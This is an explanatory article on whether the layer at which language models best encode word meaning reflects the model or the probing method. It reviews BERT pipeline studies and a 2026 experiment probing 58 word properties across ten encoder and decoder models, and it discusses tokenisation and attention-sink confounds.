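# Does the location of meaning in a language model's layers reflect the model or the probe?

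## What layer-wise probing claims and why it is disputed

A language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to continue a passage or fill in missing words. Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each token as a vector (a list of numbers), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which revises them. In layer-wise probing, researchers collect the vectors at every layer, train a small classifier or regressor (the probe) to predict some property of the text from them, and compare the scores across layers. Papers often then report the layer with the best score as the place where the model represents that property. This conclusion is disputed because the location may reflect how the researchers extracted and read the vectors rather than the model itself.

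### Layers, hidden states and two kinds of model

The stack begins with a table, usually called layer 0, that holds one fixed vector for each token in the model's vocabulary. In this table, the word "current" has the same vector in a physics textbook as in a text about bank accounts, apart from any information about its position. Marques, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) base a test of word senses on this fact in *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation*, since any separation between the two uses at a later layer can only come from the surrounding words.

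Each transformer layer revises each token's vector in two steps. Self-attention mixes in information from other tokens' vectors, and a feed-forward network then transforms each token's vector separately. The layer adds each step's output to the incoming vector. The result is the token's hidden state at that layer, which the next layer takes as input. *From Associations to Activations* (2026) follows this definition and leaves out layer 0, on the grounds that the vectors there reflect a word's identity more than its meaning in context.

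The contrast between early and later layers has practical uses. *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG* (2026) used two vectors for every word that its subjects read, one from layer 0 of Llama-3.1-8B and one from layer 20 of its 32 layers. The layer-0 vector depends only on the word itself, while the layer-20 vector also carries the preceding story. The researchers chose layer 20 over the last layer because they presumed that the last layer has more to do with the next token, so a belief about where meaning is located had already shaped the experiment.

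In an encoder-only transformer, every token can attend to the whole text. The standard example is BERT, which Google released in 2018 and trained mainly to restore masked words. A decoder-only transformer, such as those of the GPT and Llama series, has a causal mask, a rule that blocks attention to later tokens, and learns to predict the next token. *Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024) describes the decoder-only model as the most common variant of the transformer. In the sentences "the bat flew off" and "the bat broke in two", a decoder-only model gives "bat" the same hidden state at every layer, because the only earlier word is "the". In BERT, the two hidden states can differ from layer 1 onwards.

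Encoder-only and decoder-only models therefore differ in both attention mask and training task, and usually in size and age. When their layers behave differently, it is hard to tell which of these differences is the cause.

### A probing run on one property

Concreteness is the extent to which a word refers to something that people can perceive, so "brick" rates high and "justice" rates low. Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026) probed for this property, among many others, in *Where meaning lives*, and their procedure is a good example of a probing run.

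Tikhomirova and Wulff took their words from psychNorms, a collection of human word ratings and behavioural measures from dozens of studies. They selected 9,966 words that had values for as many properties as possible, so that differences between properties would not simply reflect different word lists. Each run used a random sample of 4,000 of these words.

The researcher then extracts a vector for each word at each layer. The word must appear in some text, which can be the word alone or, for example, a fixed question about its meaning. The researcher runs this text through the model and stores the word's hidden state at layer 0 and after every later layer, averaging across tokens if the word has several. BERT Large has 24 layers after layer 0, so each word gets 25 vectors of 1,024 numbers. The model's weights stay frozen, so differences between layers cannot result from the model adapting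 to the task.

The researcher then fits one probe per layer. The usual choice for ratings is ridge regression, a linear regression with a penalty on large weights. It predicts the rating of word $i$ from its hidden state $h_i$ as $\hat{y}_i = w \cdot h_i + b$, and chooses $w$ and $b$ to minimise

$$\sum_i (y_i - w \cdot h_i - b)^2 + \alpha \lVert w \rVert^2 .$$

The first term measures the errors on the training words, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty on large weights. Three of the decoder-only models that Tikhomirova and Wulff used have 5,120 numbers in each hidden state, and each probe trains on 3,200 words. With more weights than words, an unpenalised probe could match every training rating exactly, including the noise in it, and do badly on new words.

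For this reason only held-out words count towards the score. In five-fold cross-validation the 4,000 words fall into five parts of 800. The probe trains on four parts and predicts the fifth, until each part has had its turn. Tikhomirova and Wulff used a nested version, in which a further split inside the training words settles the value of $\alpha$, and they repeated the procedure ten times, which gave 50 scores for each layer. The score is the out-of-sample $R^2$:

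$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2},$$

where the sums run over held-out words and $\bar{y}$ is their average rating. A value of 1 means perfect prediction. A value of 0 means that the probe does no better than someone who gives every word the average rating.

$R^2$ can be negative, despite its name. Suppose three held-out words have ratings of 5, 3 and 1. Their average is 3 and the denominator is 8. A probe that predicts 4.5, 3 and 1.5 has a total squared error of 0.5, so $R^2$ is about 0.94. A probe that predicts 2, 4 and 3 has a total squared error of 14, so $R^2$ is −0.75. A ridge probe's $R^2$ cannot be negative on its own training words, because the probe could always set all its weights to zero and predict their average. This limit does not apply to new words. When Tikhomirova and Wulff shuffled the ratings among the words, so that the probe had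 nothing real to learn, $R^2$ ranged from −0.58 to −0.01.

The layer profile is a plot of the score against the layer number, and the peak layer is the layer with the highest score. To compare models of different depths, researchers divide the layer number by the number of layers, so layer 12 of 24 and layer 32 of 64 both have a relative depth of 0.5.

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2022) introduces notation that helps show why it is hard to tell whether such a peak reflects the model or the probe. The language model $f$, trained on a dataset $D_O$, produces a representation $f_l(x)$ of the input $x$ at layer $l$. The probe $g$, trained and tested on a second dataset $D_P$, maps this representation to the property of interest. The probe's score is $\mathrm{PERF}(g, f, D_O, D_P)$, and the peak layer is the value of $l$ at which this score is highest. Because the score depends on the researcher's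 choice of $g$ and $D_P$ as well as on $f$ and $D_O$, the peak may move if the researcher uses a different probe or a different set of words.

### The pipeline and the peak in the middle

The best-known claims about location concern BERT. In *What Does BERT Learn about the Structure of Language?*, Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah (2019) found surface features in the bottom layers, syntactic features in the middle and semantic features at the top. In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) used probes to estimate which layers matter most for eight labelling tasks, and found the same general direction: parts of speech come first, then phrases and grammatical dependencies, then semantic roles (who did what to whom), and finally coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). The "classical pipeline" in the title is older language software that carried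 out these steps one after another in separate programs.

The original claim was more cautious than the view that developed from it. Tenney and colleagues called their work exploratory and noted that it covered only one type of model. They also found that syntactic information is concentrated in a few layers, while information for the semantic tasks is spread over nearly the whole network, so their evidence located syntax much more clearly than meaning. For some of the semantic tasks, the probe weighted all layers almost equally.

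Three years later Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, re-examined both studies and concluded that the neat separation "lacks conclusive empirical support". Using a probe that also took account of token positions, training rounds and random seeds, they found regularities stronger than the one by layer, and they doubted that depth is the best way to explain BERT. The order does have some independent support. Li (2022), in *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models*, modelled the distribution of hidden states at each layer, without training a classifier, and measured how improbable the words of an odd sentence were under that distribution. Grammatical errors generally stood out at earlier layers than semantic ones, and in RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, violations of common sense did not stand out at any layer. Because Li's method is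 so different, the ordering is harder to dismiss as a product of the probe, although the results give little evidence about the exact layer at which anything peaks.

If BERT works as a pipeline, a probe's scores for meaning should climb towards the top layers, but later reports on decoder-only models describe scores that climb and then fall. *Fantastic Semantics and Where to Find Them* (Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports that higher layers carry word meaning better in models that learn to restore masked words, but not in generative models. Marques and colleagues summarise the result for Llama 2 as a peak around layers 6 to 8 of 32. In *Layer by Layer* (2025), Skean, Arefin and colleagues tested every layer on 32 text-embedding tasks and often found the best one near the middle of the network. This matters in practice because the pipeline picture encouraged people to take vectors from the final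 layer for any work on meaning.

The evidence does not divide cleanly into late peaks for encoder-only models and middle peaks for decoder-only ones. Tikhomirova and Wulff write that both patterns may be valid for their own architectures, but Skean and colleagues report better intermediate layers for BERT, which is encoder-only. "The middle" is also a loose description of the decoder results, since the peak in Llama 2 is a quarter of the way up. *Emergent effects of scaling on the functional hierarchies within large language models* (2025) reports that when Llama-3.2-3b processed short phrases such as "An apple", the meaning of the object was easiest to recover in layers 2 to 7. The scores then fell, and rose again in the final layers.

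Surface information also departs from the steady progression from word form to meaning that the pipeline view describes. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that linear probes recovered the input token from its hidden state very well in the earliest layers, poorly around mid-depth, and somewhat better later on, before declining again near the end.

These studies also differ in what they count as meaning. Tenney and colleagues labelled words and phrases inside sentences. Liu and colleagues asked whether a word has the same sense in two contexts, and compared hidden states by the angle between them. Skean and colleagues averaged over tasks such as classifying and clustering whole texts. The model, property and method all differ between studies, so we cannot tell from the disagreement alone which of them moves the peak.

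### Three answers and a test

One answer is that the method determines where meaning appears to be. On this view, a peak reflects the text around the word, the type of probe, the control or the summary statistic, and another reasonable choice would have moved it. The findings of Niu and colleagues suggest this, as does the fact that Belinkov's score depends on the probe and its dataset.

Another answer is that the location reflects the architecture. An encoder-only model, trained to restore masked words, needs information about each masked word up to the last layer, while a decoder-only model, trained to predict the next token, has to shift at some depth from representing the current word to representing the next one. If this is right, any sensible method should find the most information about meaning at different relative depths in the two types of model.

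Tikhomirova and Wulff defend the remaining answer, that the location of meaning depends on both method and architecture. They call this an interaction, which can mean that both matter or, more strictly, that the effect of the method depends on the model.

Two comparisons can tell these answers apart. If changing the method while keeping the same model moves the peak, its location is not a property of the model alone. If changing the model while keeping the same method moves the peak, the method alone cannot explain its location. *surprisal is Not a Theory* (2026) makes the second comparison, although without a probe. At each layer of three models, it measures the share of the top next-word guesses that are real words. In RoBERTa, this share starts high, falls in layers 6 to 8 as the guesses become fragments and punctuation, and then recovers. The curves for GPT-2 and Pythia look strikingly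 different from RoBERTa's and from each other. GPT-2 and Pythia are both decoder-only, so a difference between two models is not enough to show a difference between two architectures.

The same method can also give two models different amounts of context. If the target word is in the middle of a sentence, an encoder-only model can use both halves of the sentence to compute the word's hidden state, while a decoder-only model can use only the first half. If the word is presented alone, neither model has any context. Moving from isolated words to sentences therefore adds more information for the encoder-only model than for the decoder-only model, which is a good reason to expect an interaction in the strict sense.

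Suppose an encoder-only and a decoder-only model both peak at a relative depth of 0.8 under method A, but at 0.7 and 0.4 respectively under method B. A researcher who uses only A will report that architecture makes no difference, while one who uses only B will report a large effect. Changing the method moves the peak by 0.1 in the encoder-only model and by 0.4 in the decoder-only model, and researchers can detect this only by running every model under every method.

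## An experiment that varied the model and the extraction method together

In a January 2026 study, Tikhomirova and Wulff extracted word vectors from five encoder-only and five decoder-only models, using the same three methods on each model. They kept the words, the ratings and the type of probe the same throughout.

### The properties, the models and the three methods

All 58 properties come from psychNorms. *Probing the contents of semantic representations from text, behavior, and brain data* (Hussain, Mata and colleagues, 2024) compiled this collection from 292 sets of word norms. A word norm is a list of words with a value for each, such as an average rating or response time. Tikhomirova and Wulff kept the 58 norms that cover the most words and sorted them into 17 categories.

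Sixteen of the properties are counts from text corpora: ten measure how often a word occurs, and six measure the variety of contexts in which it occurs. Nearly all the others come from people's ratings or their performance on tasks. Volunteers rated how pleasant a word is (valence), how much excitement it evokes (arousal), how much control it suggests (dominance), how strongly they experience the thing it names by smell or taste, and which parts of the body they use to interact with that thing. The performance measures include the time people need to decide whether a string of letters is a real word (lexical decision). At least 22 of the 58 properties concern how common a word is or how easily people recognise and pronounce it, which is not meaning in the ordinary sense. Including them allowed a comparison between lexical and semantic properties.

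Of the 9,966 words, 52% are nouns, 22% are verbs and 19% are adjectives. The median word ranks 9,201st in a frequency list of 57,214 words from film and television subtitles.

The models differ greatly in size. Parameters are the numbers that a model learns in training.

| Model | Type | Parameters | Layers | Numbers per hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT Large | encoder-only | 336 million | 24 | 1,024 |
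| RoBERTa Large | encoder-only | 355 million | 24 | 1,024 |
| DeBERTa-v3 Large | encoder-only | 304 million | 24 | 1,024 |
| BGE-M3 | encoder-only | 567 million | 24 | 1,024 |
| Jina-v3 | encoder-only | 570 million | 24 | 1,024 |
| Phi-4 | decoder-only | 14 billion | 40 | 5,120 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | decoder-only | 20 billion | 24 | 2,880 |
| Mistral-24B | decoder-only | 24 billion | 40 | 5,120 |
| Gemma-3-27B | decoder-only | 27 billion | 62 | 5,376 |
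| Qwen3-32B | decoder-only | 32 billion | 64 | 5,120 |

The five encoder-only models are not independent cases. BGE-M3 and Jina-v3 are both embedding models, trained to turn whole texts into vectors for tasks such as search. *M3-Embedding* (2024) reports that BGE-M3 started from XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual relative of RoBERTa, and *Soft Contextualized Encoder For User Defined Text Classification* (2026) reports that Jina-v3 is based on the large version of XLM-RoBERTa.

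In isolated extraction, the model receives only the word. In template extraction, it receives the question "What is the meaning of the word [word]?" In averaged extraction, it receives 50 sentences that contain the word, drawn at random from C4, a large collection of web text. The researchers then averaged the word's 50 hidden states at each layer. Pilot tests showed little benefit from using more than 50 sentences. The template and averaged methods both put the word in context, but the template is the same for every word, whereas natural sentences contain clues about the particular word.

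The ten models have 360 layers in total, including layer 0. Combining these layers with three methods and 58 properties gives 62,640 combinations, each with its own set of probes.

The main measure is selectivity, the score on the real ratings minus the score that the same kind of probe achieves when the ratings are shuffled among the words:

$$R^2_{\mathrm{sel}} = R^2_{\mathrm{obs}} - R^2_{\mathrm{rand}} .$$

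The scores on shuffled ratings are negative, so selectivity is higher than the raw $R^2$. At the first layer of Gemma-3, for example, averaged extraction gives a mean raw $R^2$ of 0.56 and a mean selectivity of 0.72, which implies a shuffled score of about −0.16.

### What the extraction method changed

Moving from isolated to contextualised extraction raised median selectivity by 0.112 and median raw $R^2$ by 0.106, and made all 58 properties easier to decode. The next table gives mean selectivity over the 58 properties at each model's best layer under the three methods, and at the first and last layers under averaged extraction.

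| Model | Isolated, best | Template, best | Averaged, best | Averaged, first | Averaged, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT Large | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| RoBERTa Large | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| DeBERTa-v3 Large | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| BGE-M3 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.44 | 0.58 |
| Jina-v3 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| Phi-4 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
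| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Mistral-24B | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.63 |

Averaging over natural sentences improved little on the template. The difference at the best layer is at most 0.03 in nine of the ten models, and only Qwen3 gained as much as 0.10. Tikhomirova and Wulff describe the averaged method as consistently better, but Gemma-3's best layer has a higher raw $R^2$ with the template (0.61) than with averaged sentences (0.59). They doubt that the gain justifies running 50 sentences per word, and they suggest the template for large studies.

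The extraction method also changed the shape of the layer profile. Isolated words gave sharper, later peaks, while contextualised extraction gave flatter profiles that stayed at 80 to 90% of their peak through much of the network. In Mistral, the first layer reached 62% of the best layer's selectivity with isolated words and 87% with averaged extraction. A researcher who used only isolated words would conclude that Mistral builds up this information towards a particular depth, while one who used natural sentences would find it readable in almost every layer, with a modest peak partway through.

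Tikhomirova and Wulff judge that the extraction method affects results about as much as differences between models or architectures do. The scores in their table support this. With averaged extraction, the best layer's score ranges from 0.62 to 0.75 across models, a spread of 0.13. Switching from isolated to averaged extraction raises a single model's best score by 0.02 to 0.19. The evidence on location is less exact, because they show the later peaks in charts and describe them in words but don't report how far the peak moved on average.

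The table also contains an interaction in the strict sense. The decoder-only models gained more from sentences than the encoder-only models did, even though decoder-only models can use only the words before the target. The best layers gained 0.13 on average in the decoder-only models and 0.06 in the encoder-only models. The gains in raw $R^2$ differ in the same direction, at 0.09 and 0.06.

Tokenisation may explain this better than attention does. RoBERTa gained 0.15, slightly more than the average decoder-only model, while the other four encoder-only models gained 0.05 or less. The same division appears at the first layer, where context can have had little or no effect. There, switching from isolated to averaged extraction changes selectivity by 0.03 or less in BERT, DeBERTa, BGE-M3 and Jina-v3, but raises it from 0.32 to 0.61 in RoBERTa and by 0.12 to 0.27 in the decoder-only models. The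 tokenisers of RoBERTa and many decoder-only models treat a word after a space as a different token from the same word at the start of a text. If the isolated words had no space before them, these models may have received many words in unusual pieces, which their early layers would have had to combine first. That would lower the scores, delay the peak and look like an effect of missing context. The published figures are not enough to confirm this explanation, but they suggest that part of the difference between isolated and contextualised words is unrelated to meaning in context.

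### Differences between models and between the two types

With the extraction method held constant, the breadth of the profile varied more between individual models than between the two types. Tikhomirova and Wulff contrast RoBERTa's broad profile with that of Qwen3, whose selectivity peaks sharply in the middle layers. Under averaged extraction, selectivity in RoBERTa's first and last layers is 0.06 lower than in its best layer. In Qwen3, it is 0.13 lower in the first layer and 0.10 lower in the last.

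These two models fit the idea that encoder-only models spread information widely and decoder-only models concentrate it, but others do not. The first and last layers of GPT-OSS, a decoder-only model, are only 0.03 and 0.05 below its best layer, smaller drops than RoBERTa's. The first layers of BGE-M3 and Jina-v3, both encoder-only, are 0.18 below their best, the largest drop of all ten models. Tikhomirova and Wulff still see a slight tendency towards broader profiles in encoder-only models and steeper declines in decoder-only ones, but they treat it as secondary to the variation between individual models.

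The two types differ more clearly near the output. No property in any model had its highest selectivity at the final layer, so Tikhomirova and Wulff also counted the best layers in the last fifth of the layers. By selectivity, 0.86% of the best layers were there in decoder-only models and 7.41% in encoder-only models. By raw $R^2$, the shares were 0.52% and 29.66%. The selectivity shares match 5 and 43 cases out of 580, and the raw shares match 3 and 172. The 580 cases are the combinations of five models, 58 properties and the two contextualised methods.

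If best layers were spread evenly across the network, 20% of them would fall in the last fifth. Decoder-only models are far below that on either measure. Encoder-only models are below it by selectivity but above it by raw $R^2$, so whether their late layers look unusually poor or unusually good depends on the measure. The gap between the two types is 29 percentage points by raw $R^2$ but under 7 by selectivity. A study that reported only raw $R^2$ could cite the larger gap to support the older view that meaning in BERT-like models sits near the top. The two measures can disagree because the score on shuffled ratings also changes from layer to layer.

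In the last fifth of the network, average selectivity was only 0.07 below the best layer in decoder-only models and 0.054 below it in encoder-only models. Both gaps are smaller than the 0.112 gap between isolated and contextualised extraction, so someone who wants readable word vectors would gain more by giving the word some context than by searching for the best layer.

### The order in which properties become readable

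For each property in each model, Tikhomirova and Wulff computed the centre of mass, which is the average layer position weighted by how far each layer's selectivity exceeds that of the weakest layer. Their most general finding is the order of the properties rather than their exact layers, with lexical properties having shallower centres than affective and experiential ones.

Under averaged extraction, frequency and semantic diversity come first, followed by semantic neighbourhood (how close a word is to its nearest neighbours in meaning) and age of acquisition. Word recognition, naming and familiarity come next, then concreteness. Arousal, sensory experience, valence and dominance lie deeper. The deepest category is semantic decision, which measures how quickly and accurately people judge whether a word is concrete or abstract. Among the individual properties, ratings of smell and taste are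 among the deepest.

To measure how far two models share this order, Tikhomirova and Wulff ranked the 58 properties by centre of mass in each model and calculated Spearman's rank correlation, which is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

when there are no ties. Here $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of property $i$, and $n$ is 58. A value of 1 means an identical order, 0 means no consistent relation, and −1 means the reverse order. They state that every pair of models exceeds 0.30 under averaged extraction and that values within each type reach above 0.70.

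The paper's own correlation matrix is slightly less favourable. Two of the 45 pairs are below 0.30: DeBERTa with Mistral (0.23) and DeBERTa with Qwen3 (0.24). Of the 20 pairs in which both models are encoder-only or both are decoder-only, 13 are above 0.70. The average correlation is 0.81 among encoder-only models, 0.75 among decoder-only models and 0.55 between the two types. BGE-M3 and Jina-v3 have the highest correlation, 0.99, and a likely reason is that both derive from XLM-RoBERTa.

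A correlation of 0.30 is weak agreement. For roughly bell-shaped data, two randomly chosen properties would be in the same order of depth in both models about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for unrelated models and about 75% for models with a correlation of 0.70. If the 58 properties were independent, a correlation of 0.30 would be somewhat larger than chance usually produces, but ten of them measure word frequency and several others are close variants of one another. If there were only 17 independent cases, one for each category, the correlation would need to be nearly 0.5 to pass the usual 5% test.

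Even a perfect rank correlation would give no information about absolute location. If one model had all its centres between relative depths of 0.2 and 0.3 and another between 0.6 and 0.9, the correlation would be 1 as long as the order was the same. So although the two models share an order, any one property could be most readable at very different depths in each.

The frequency and diversity measures also account for much of the agreement between the types. Tikhomirova and Wulff repeated the analysis without these 16 properties and called the correlations robust. This mostly holds within the types, where the correlations average 0.63 and 0.67. But the average between the types falls from 0.55 to 0.34, and DeBERTa's correlations with the five decoder-only models all lie between −0.19 and 0.04. Frequency comes early in most models, but the order of the remaining 42 properties varies much more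 between them.

The method matters here too. With isolated words, the average correlation among decoder-only models drops from 0.75 to 0.36, and the correlation between Gemma-3 and Mistral is −0.12. Concreteness moves from ninth to fourth place among the 17 categories, while familiarity, a lexical property, moves from eighth to sixteenth and ends up deeper than valence. Replacing selectivity with raw $R^2$ reduces agreement between models more. Under averaged extraction, 17 of the 45 correlations become negative, including all nine that involve DeBERTa.

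The broad sequence still holds when the results are averaged over the ten models. Frequency and semantic diversity come first and semantic decision last under all three extraction methods and with both measures, and valence and dominance are always in the deeper half. This is good evidence that lexical properties generally come before affective ones, but weaker evidence that every model follows the same order, because that claim depends on using contextualised extraction and measuring selectivity.

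### Limits of the study

All the probes are linear, so a layer that stores valence in a form they cannot detect will score low even though the information is there. Tikhomirova and Wulff therefore interpret their profiles as measures of linear accessibility. They also note that a high score does not guarantee that the model uses the property when it generates text.

The words and ratings are all English. Valence, concreteness and social meaning may work differently in other languages, and words may be split into tokens differently.

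Many of the properties are correlated. Common words tend to be familiar, and people learn them early and recognise them quickly, so a probe for age of acquisition can score well by detecting word frequency. Shuffling the ratings does not rule this out, because it also breaks their link with frequency. Since the categories overlap in what they measure, a small difference in depth between two of them need not reflect two separate kinds of information.

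The study also can't separate the effects of architecture from those of training or size. At least some of the decoder-only models had further training to follow instructions, while BGE-M3 and Jina-v3 had further training for search. The smallest decoder-only model has about 25 times as many parameters as the largest encoder-only one.

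## How extracting and pooling vectors moves the peak

Before fitting a probe, researchers have to turn each word or text into one vector per layer. For a word, they choose the surrounding text, the word's position in it, and a rule for merging vectors if the tokeniser splits the word into pieces. For a sentence, they choose a readout. Each choice can change the layer profile even when the model and the probe stay the same.

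### The text around the word

Most earlier studies used a single extraction method. Tikhomirova and Wulff report that some placed the word in a fixed template. Chang and Chen (2019) used single natural sentences, while Bommasani, Davis and Cardie (2020) averaged over many sentences.

Averaged extraction takes the mean of a word's hidden states from 50 sentences. Each state is the sum of a part shared across sentences and a part specific to its sentence. If the sentence-specific parts are independent, averaging cuts their variance to a fiftieth. This helps a probe for concreteness, because "brick" has the same rating in every sentence. At layer 0, averaging removes almost nothing, since "brick" starts from the same vector in every sentence. Averaging should therefore help deeper layers more and move the peak deeper than it would be with a single sentence. It also blends the different senses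 of a word such as "bat".

Putting a word in a template adds no evidence about what that word means, but it gave a higher best score than isolated words in all ten models that Tikhomirova and Wulff tested. The improvement must therefore come from how the tokeniser and the model process the word.

### A single token with nothing before it

Suppose that "brick" is one token, and that a researcher gives it alone to a decoder-only model without a start token (a special token that some models place before every text). Each layer has several attention heads, which are separate attention operations that run in parallel. In the notation of Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, slightly simplified here, the weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$ in one head is

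$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{k \le i} \exp(s_{ik})},$$

where $s_{ij}$ measures how well the two tokens match. The sum stops at $i$ because of the causal mask. For the first token, $i = 0$, the sum has only one term, so $\alpha_{00} = 1$ whatever the value of $s_{00}$. The head has nothing to choose between, and its output is a fixed matrix $W^{(\ell,h)}$ times the token's own vector. Leaving out the normalisation steps, which also depend only on this vector, the whole layer computes

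$$z_0 = x_0^{(\ell)} + W^{(\ell)}\left[W^{(\ell,1)}x_0^{(\ell)}; \dots; W^{(\ell,H)}x_0^{(\ell)}\right], \qquad x_0^{(\ell+1)} = z_0 + \psi^{(\ell)}(z_0),$$

where $H$ is the number of heads, $W^{(\ell)}$ combines their outputs, and $\psi^{(\ell)}$ is the feed-forward network. Everything on the right-hand side is either a frozen weight or the vector from the layer below. If $F_\ell$ stands for this whole computation, the hidden state after $L$ layers is

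$$x_0^{(L)} = F_{L-1}(\dots F_1(F_0(x_0^{(0)}))\dots).$$

At every layer, the hidden state of an isolated one-token word is a fixed function of its layer-0 vector. One could compute each layer's vectors once and store them in a table with one row per vocabulary item, like the table at layer 0.

Two words with the same representation at layer 0 therefore have the same representation at every later layer. A later layer can still make a property easier for a linear probe to read, because the functions $F_\ell$ are non-linear and their weights store what the model learned about the word in training. A rising profile for isolated words therefore reflects a real property of the model, but it can't show how the model builds meaning from context.

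BERT normally places a classification token before the text and a separator token after it. "Brick" can then attend to three tokens, and the two special tokens can take in information from "brick" and pass it back at the next layer. In a decoder-only model with a start token, "brick" can attend to the start token and to itself. In both cases the word's hidden state still depends only on the word, because the special tokens are always the same, but some of the word's attention can go to other tokens. Suppose a head usually gives 90% of its weight to a start token that contributes almost nothing to the output, and 10% to the word. Without the start token, the word gets all the weight and contributes ten times as much.

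GPT-OSS, one of the ten models in Tikhomirova and Wulff's experiment, is a partial exception. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues note that each of its attention heads has an extra learned term in the softmax denominator, which takes up some of the attention weight without contributing a vector. A single token's weight on itself is therefore below 1, but its hidden state is still a fixed function of the layer-0 vector.

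### Attention sinks and massive activations

The first position in a decoder-only model is also unusual in ordinary text. Many heads put a large share of their attention on one token that carries little meaning, usually the first, which researchers call an attention sink. A common explanation is that attention weights must add up to 1, so a head with nothing useful to contribute must still put its weight somewhere. The sink token adds almost nothing to the head's output, so attending to it leaves the head with little effect.

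The start token usually has massive activations, a few values in its hidden state that are thousands of times larger than normal. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues ran six decoder-only models on about 7,500 mathematics problems and found that the length of the start token's vector rose by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, typically within the first few layers. The share of attention heads that used the token as a sink rose at about the same depth.

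This also happens in models without a start token, such as Qwen3-4B, which Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*. Until layer 7, the first token's vector was about as long as the others. At layer 7, the normalisation step and the feed-forward network together made it far longer, and it stayed long through the middle layers. From layer 7 on, it also pointed in nearly the same direction whatever the input. Across ten models, this growth began between layers 2 and 7.

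Shi and colleagues used inputs from about 10 tokens to more than 1,000, so they did not test single words directly. But the derivation above shows that the first token's hidden state cannot depend on anything that follows it, so a word given alone has the same hidden states as it would at the start of a long text. It is still uncertain whether every dictionary word becomes a sink in the first position, because they varied the task and the length of the input rather than the first word.

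If most words do, then under isolated extraction the probe receives vectors of the form $h_i = a_i u + \delta_i$, where $u$ is the common direction, $a_i$ is very large, and $\delta_i$ is what distinguishes word $i$ from other words. If $a_i$ were the same for every word, the probe's constant term would absorb $a_i u$. But if $a_i$ is about 1,000, a 1% variation is about 10 units, or ten times the length of an ordinary hidden state on this scale. The largest difference between words would then have little to do with their meaning.

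Rescaling the vectors to a length of 1 is also a problem because it makes $\delta_i$ about a thousand times smaller. The probe then needs weights a thousand times larger to make the same prediction, which increases the ridge penalty by a factor of a million. Standardising each dimension afterwards would largely undo this. Tikhomirova and Wulff describe their vectors as "post-norm", which may refer to such a rescaling, but they don't mention standardisation. They chose penalty strengths between 1,000 and 10,000.

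Massive activations could also explain why peaks come later for isolated words. If these activations hide the word's properties from a linear probe, the profile should fall at the layer where they begin and recover only where they shrink. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that the start token's vector stops growing or shrinks in roughly the last 15% of layers, while the other tokens' vectors grow. But Shi and colleagues saw the first token in Qwen3-4B develop massive activations again in the last two layers, so the profile may not recover late in every model.

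This may have affected the experiment on 58 word properties, depending partly on whether the decoder-only models received a start token, which Tikhomirova and Wulff do not report. Qwen3-32B, from the same family as Qwen3-4B, improved more than any other model when they replaced isolated words with natural sentences. This fits the explanation but doesn't establish it. Qwen3-32B also scored much lower with the template than with natural sentences, even though the template moves the word out of the first position. Massive activations that begin at layer 7, as in Qwen3-4B, also can't explain the gap between isolated and contextualised words at the first layer. Tokenisation is a more likely reason for that gap.

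A researcher could test this by giving each model the same isolated words with and without a start token, keeping the space before the word the same. If the peak moves, the first position is responsible.

### Split words and words at the start of a sentence

When the tokeniser splits a word, the researcher has to reduce several token vectors to one. Tikhomirova and Wulff averaged them, but another option is to keep only the last one.

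The choice matters more in decoder-only models. If a tokeniser splits "unhappiness" into "un", "happi" and "ness", the vector for "un" cannot contain anything about the rest of the word. When the words are input without context, it is identical to the vector for "un" in "unlock". Only the last piece's vector can reflect the whole word, so averaging mixes it with two vectors that reflect only part of the word. In an encoder-only model, every piece's vector can reflect the whole word from layer 1 onwards.

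A list with many split words should produce a later peak than a list of one-token words, because both kinds of model have to combine the pieces of a split word first. Tikhomirova and Wulff used the same merging rule throughout, so their results do not show how large this effect is.

Averaging the vectors of a word's pieces can also spread a massive activation from one piece to the whole word's vector. Suppose a decoder-only model has no start token, and the first piece of an isolated word has a vector of length 1,000 while the other pieces have vectors of length 1. The average has a length of about 500 for a word in two pieces and 333 for a word in three. The averaged vectors would then differ most by the number of pieces. Since rare words tend to have more pieces, a probe could use this difference alone to predict word frequency quite well, along with familiarity and age of acquisition,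 which are related to frequency.

The same problem can arise with natural sentences. If the target word comes first in one of its 50 sentences, and its vector there has a length of 1,000, that sentence contributes a vector of length 20 to the average. The other 49 together contribute a vector no longer than 0.98, so the one sentence would determine most of the result. Researchers can avoid this by adding a start token, leaving out sentences that begin with the target word, or rescaling the vectors before averaging them. Tikhomirova and Wulff do not report where the target words occurred in their sentences.

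### Sinks and compression in the middle layers

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also connect massive activations to the peaks often found in the middle layers of decoder-only models. Skean and colleagues had observed that hidden states in these layers are compressed, meaning most of their variation lies along a few directions. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues show that a single token with massive activations is enough to produce this compression.

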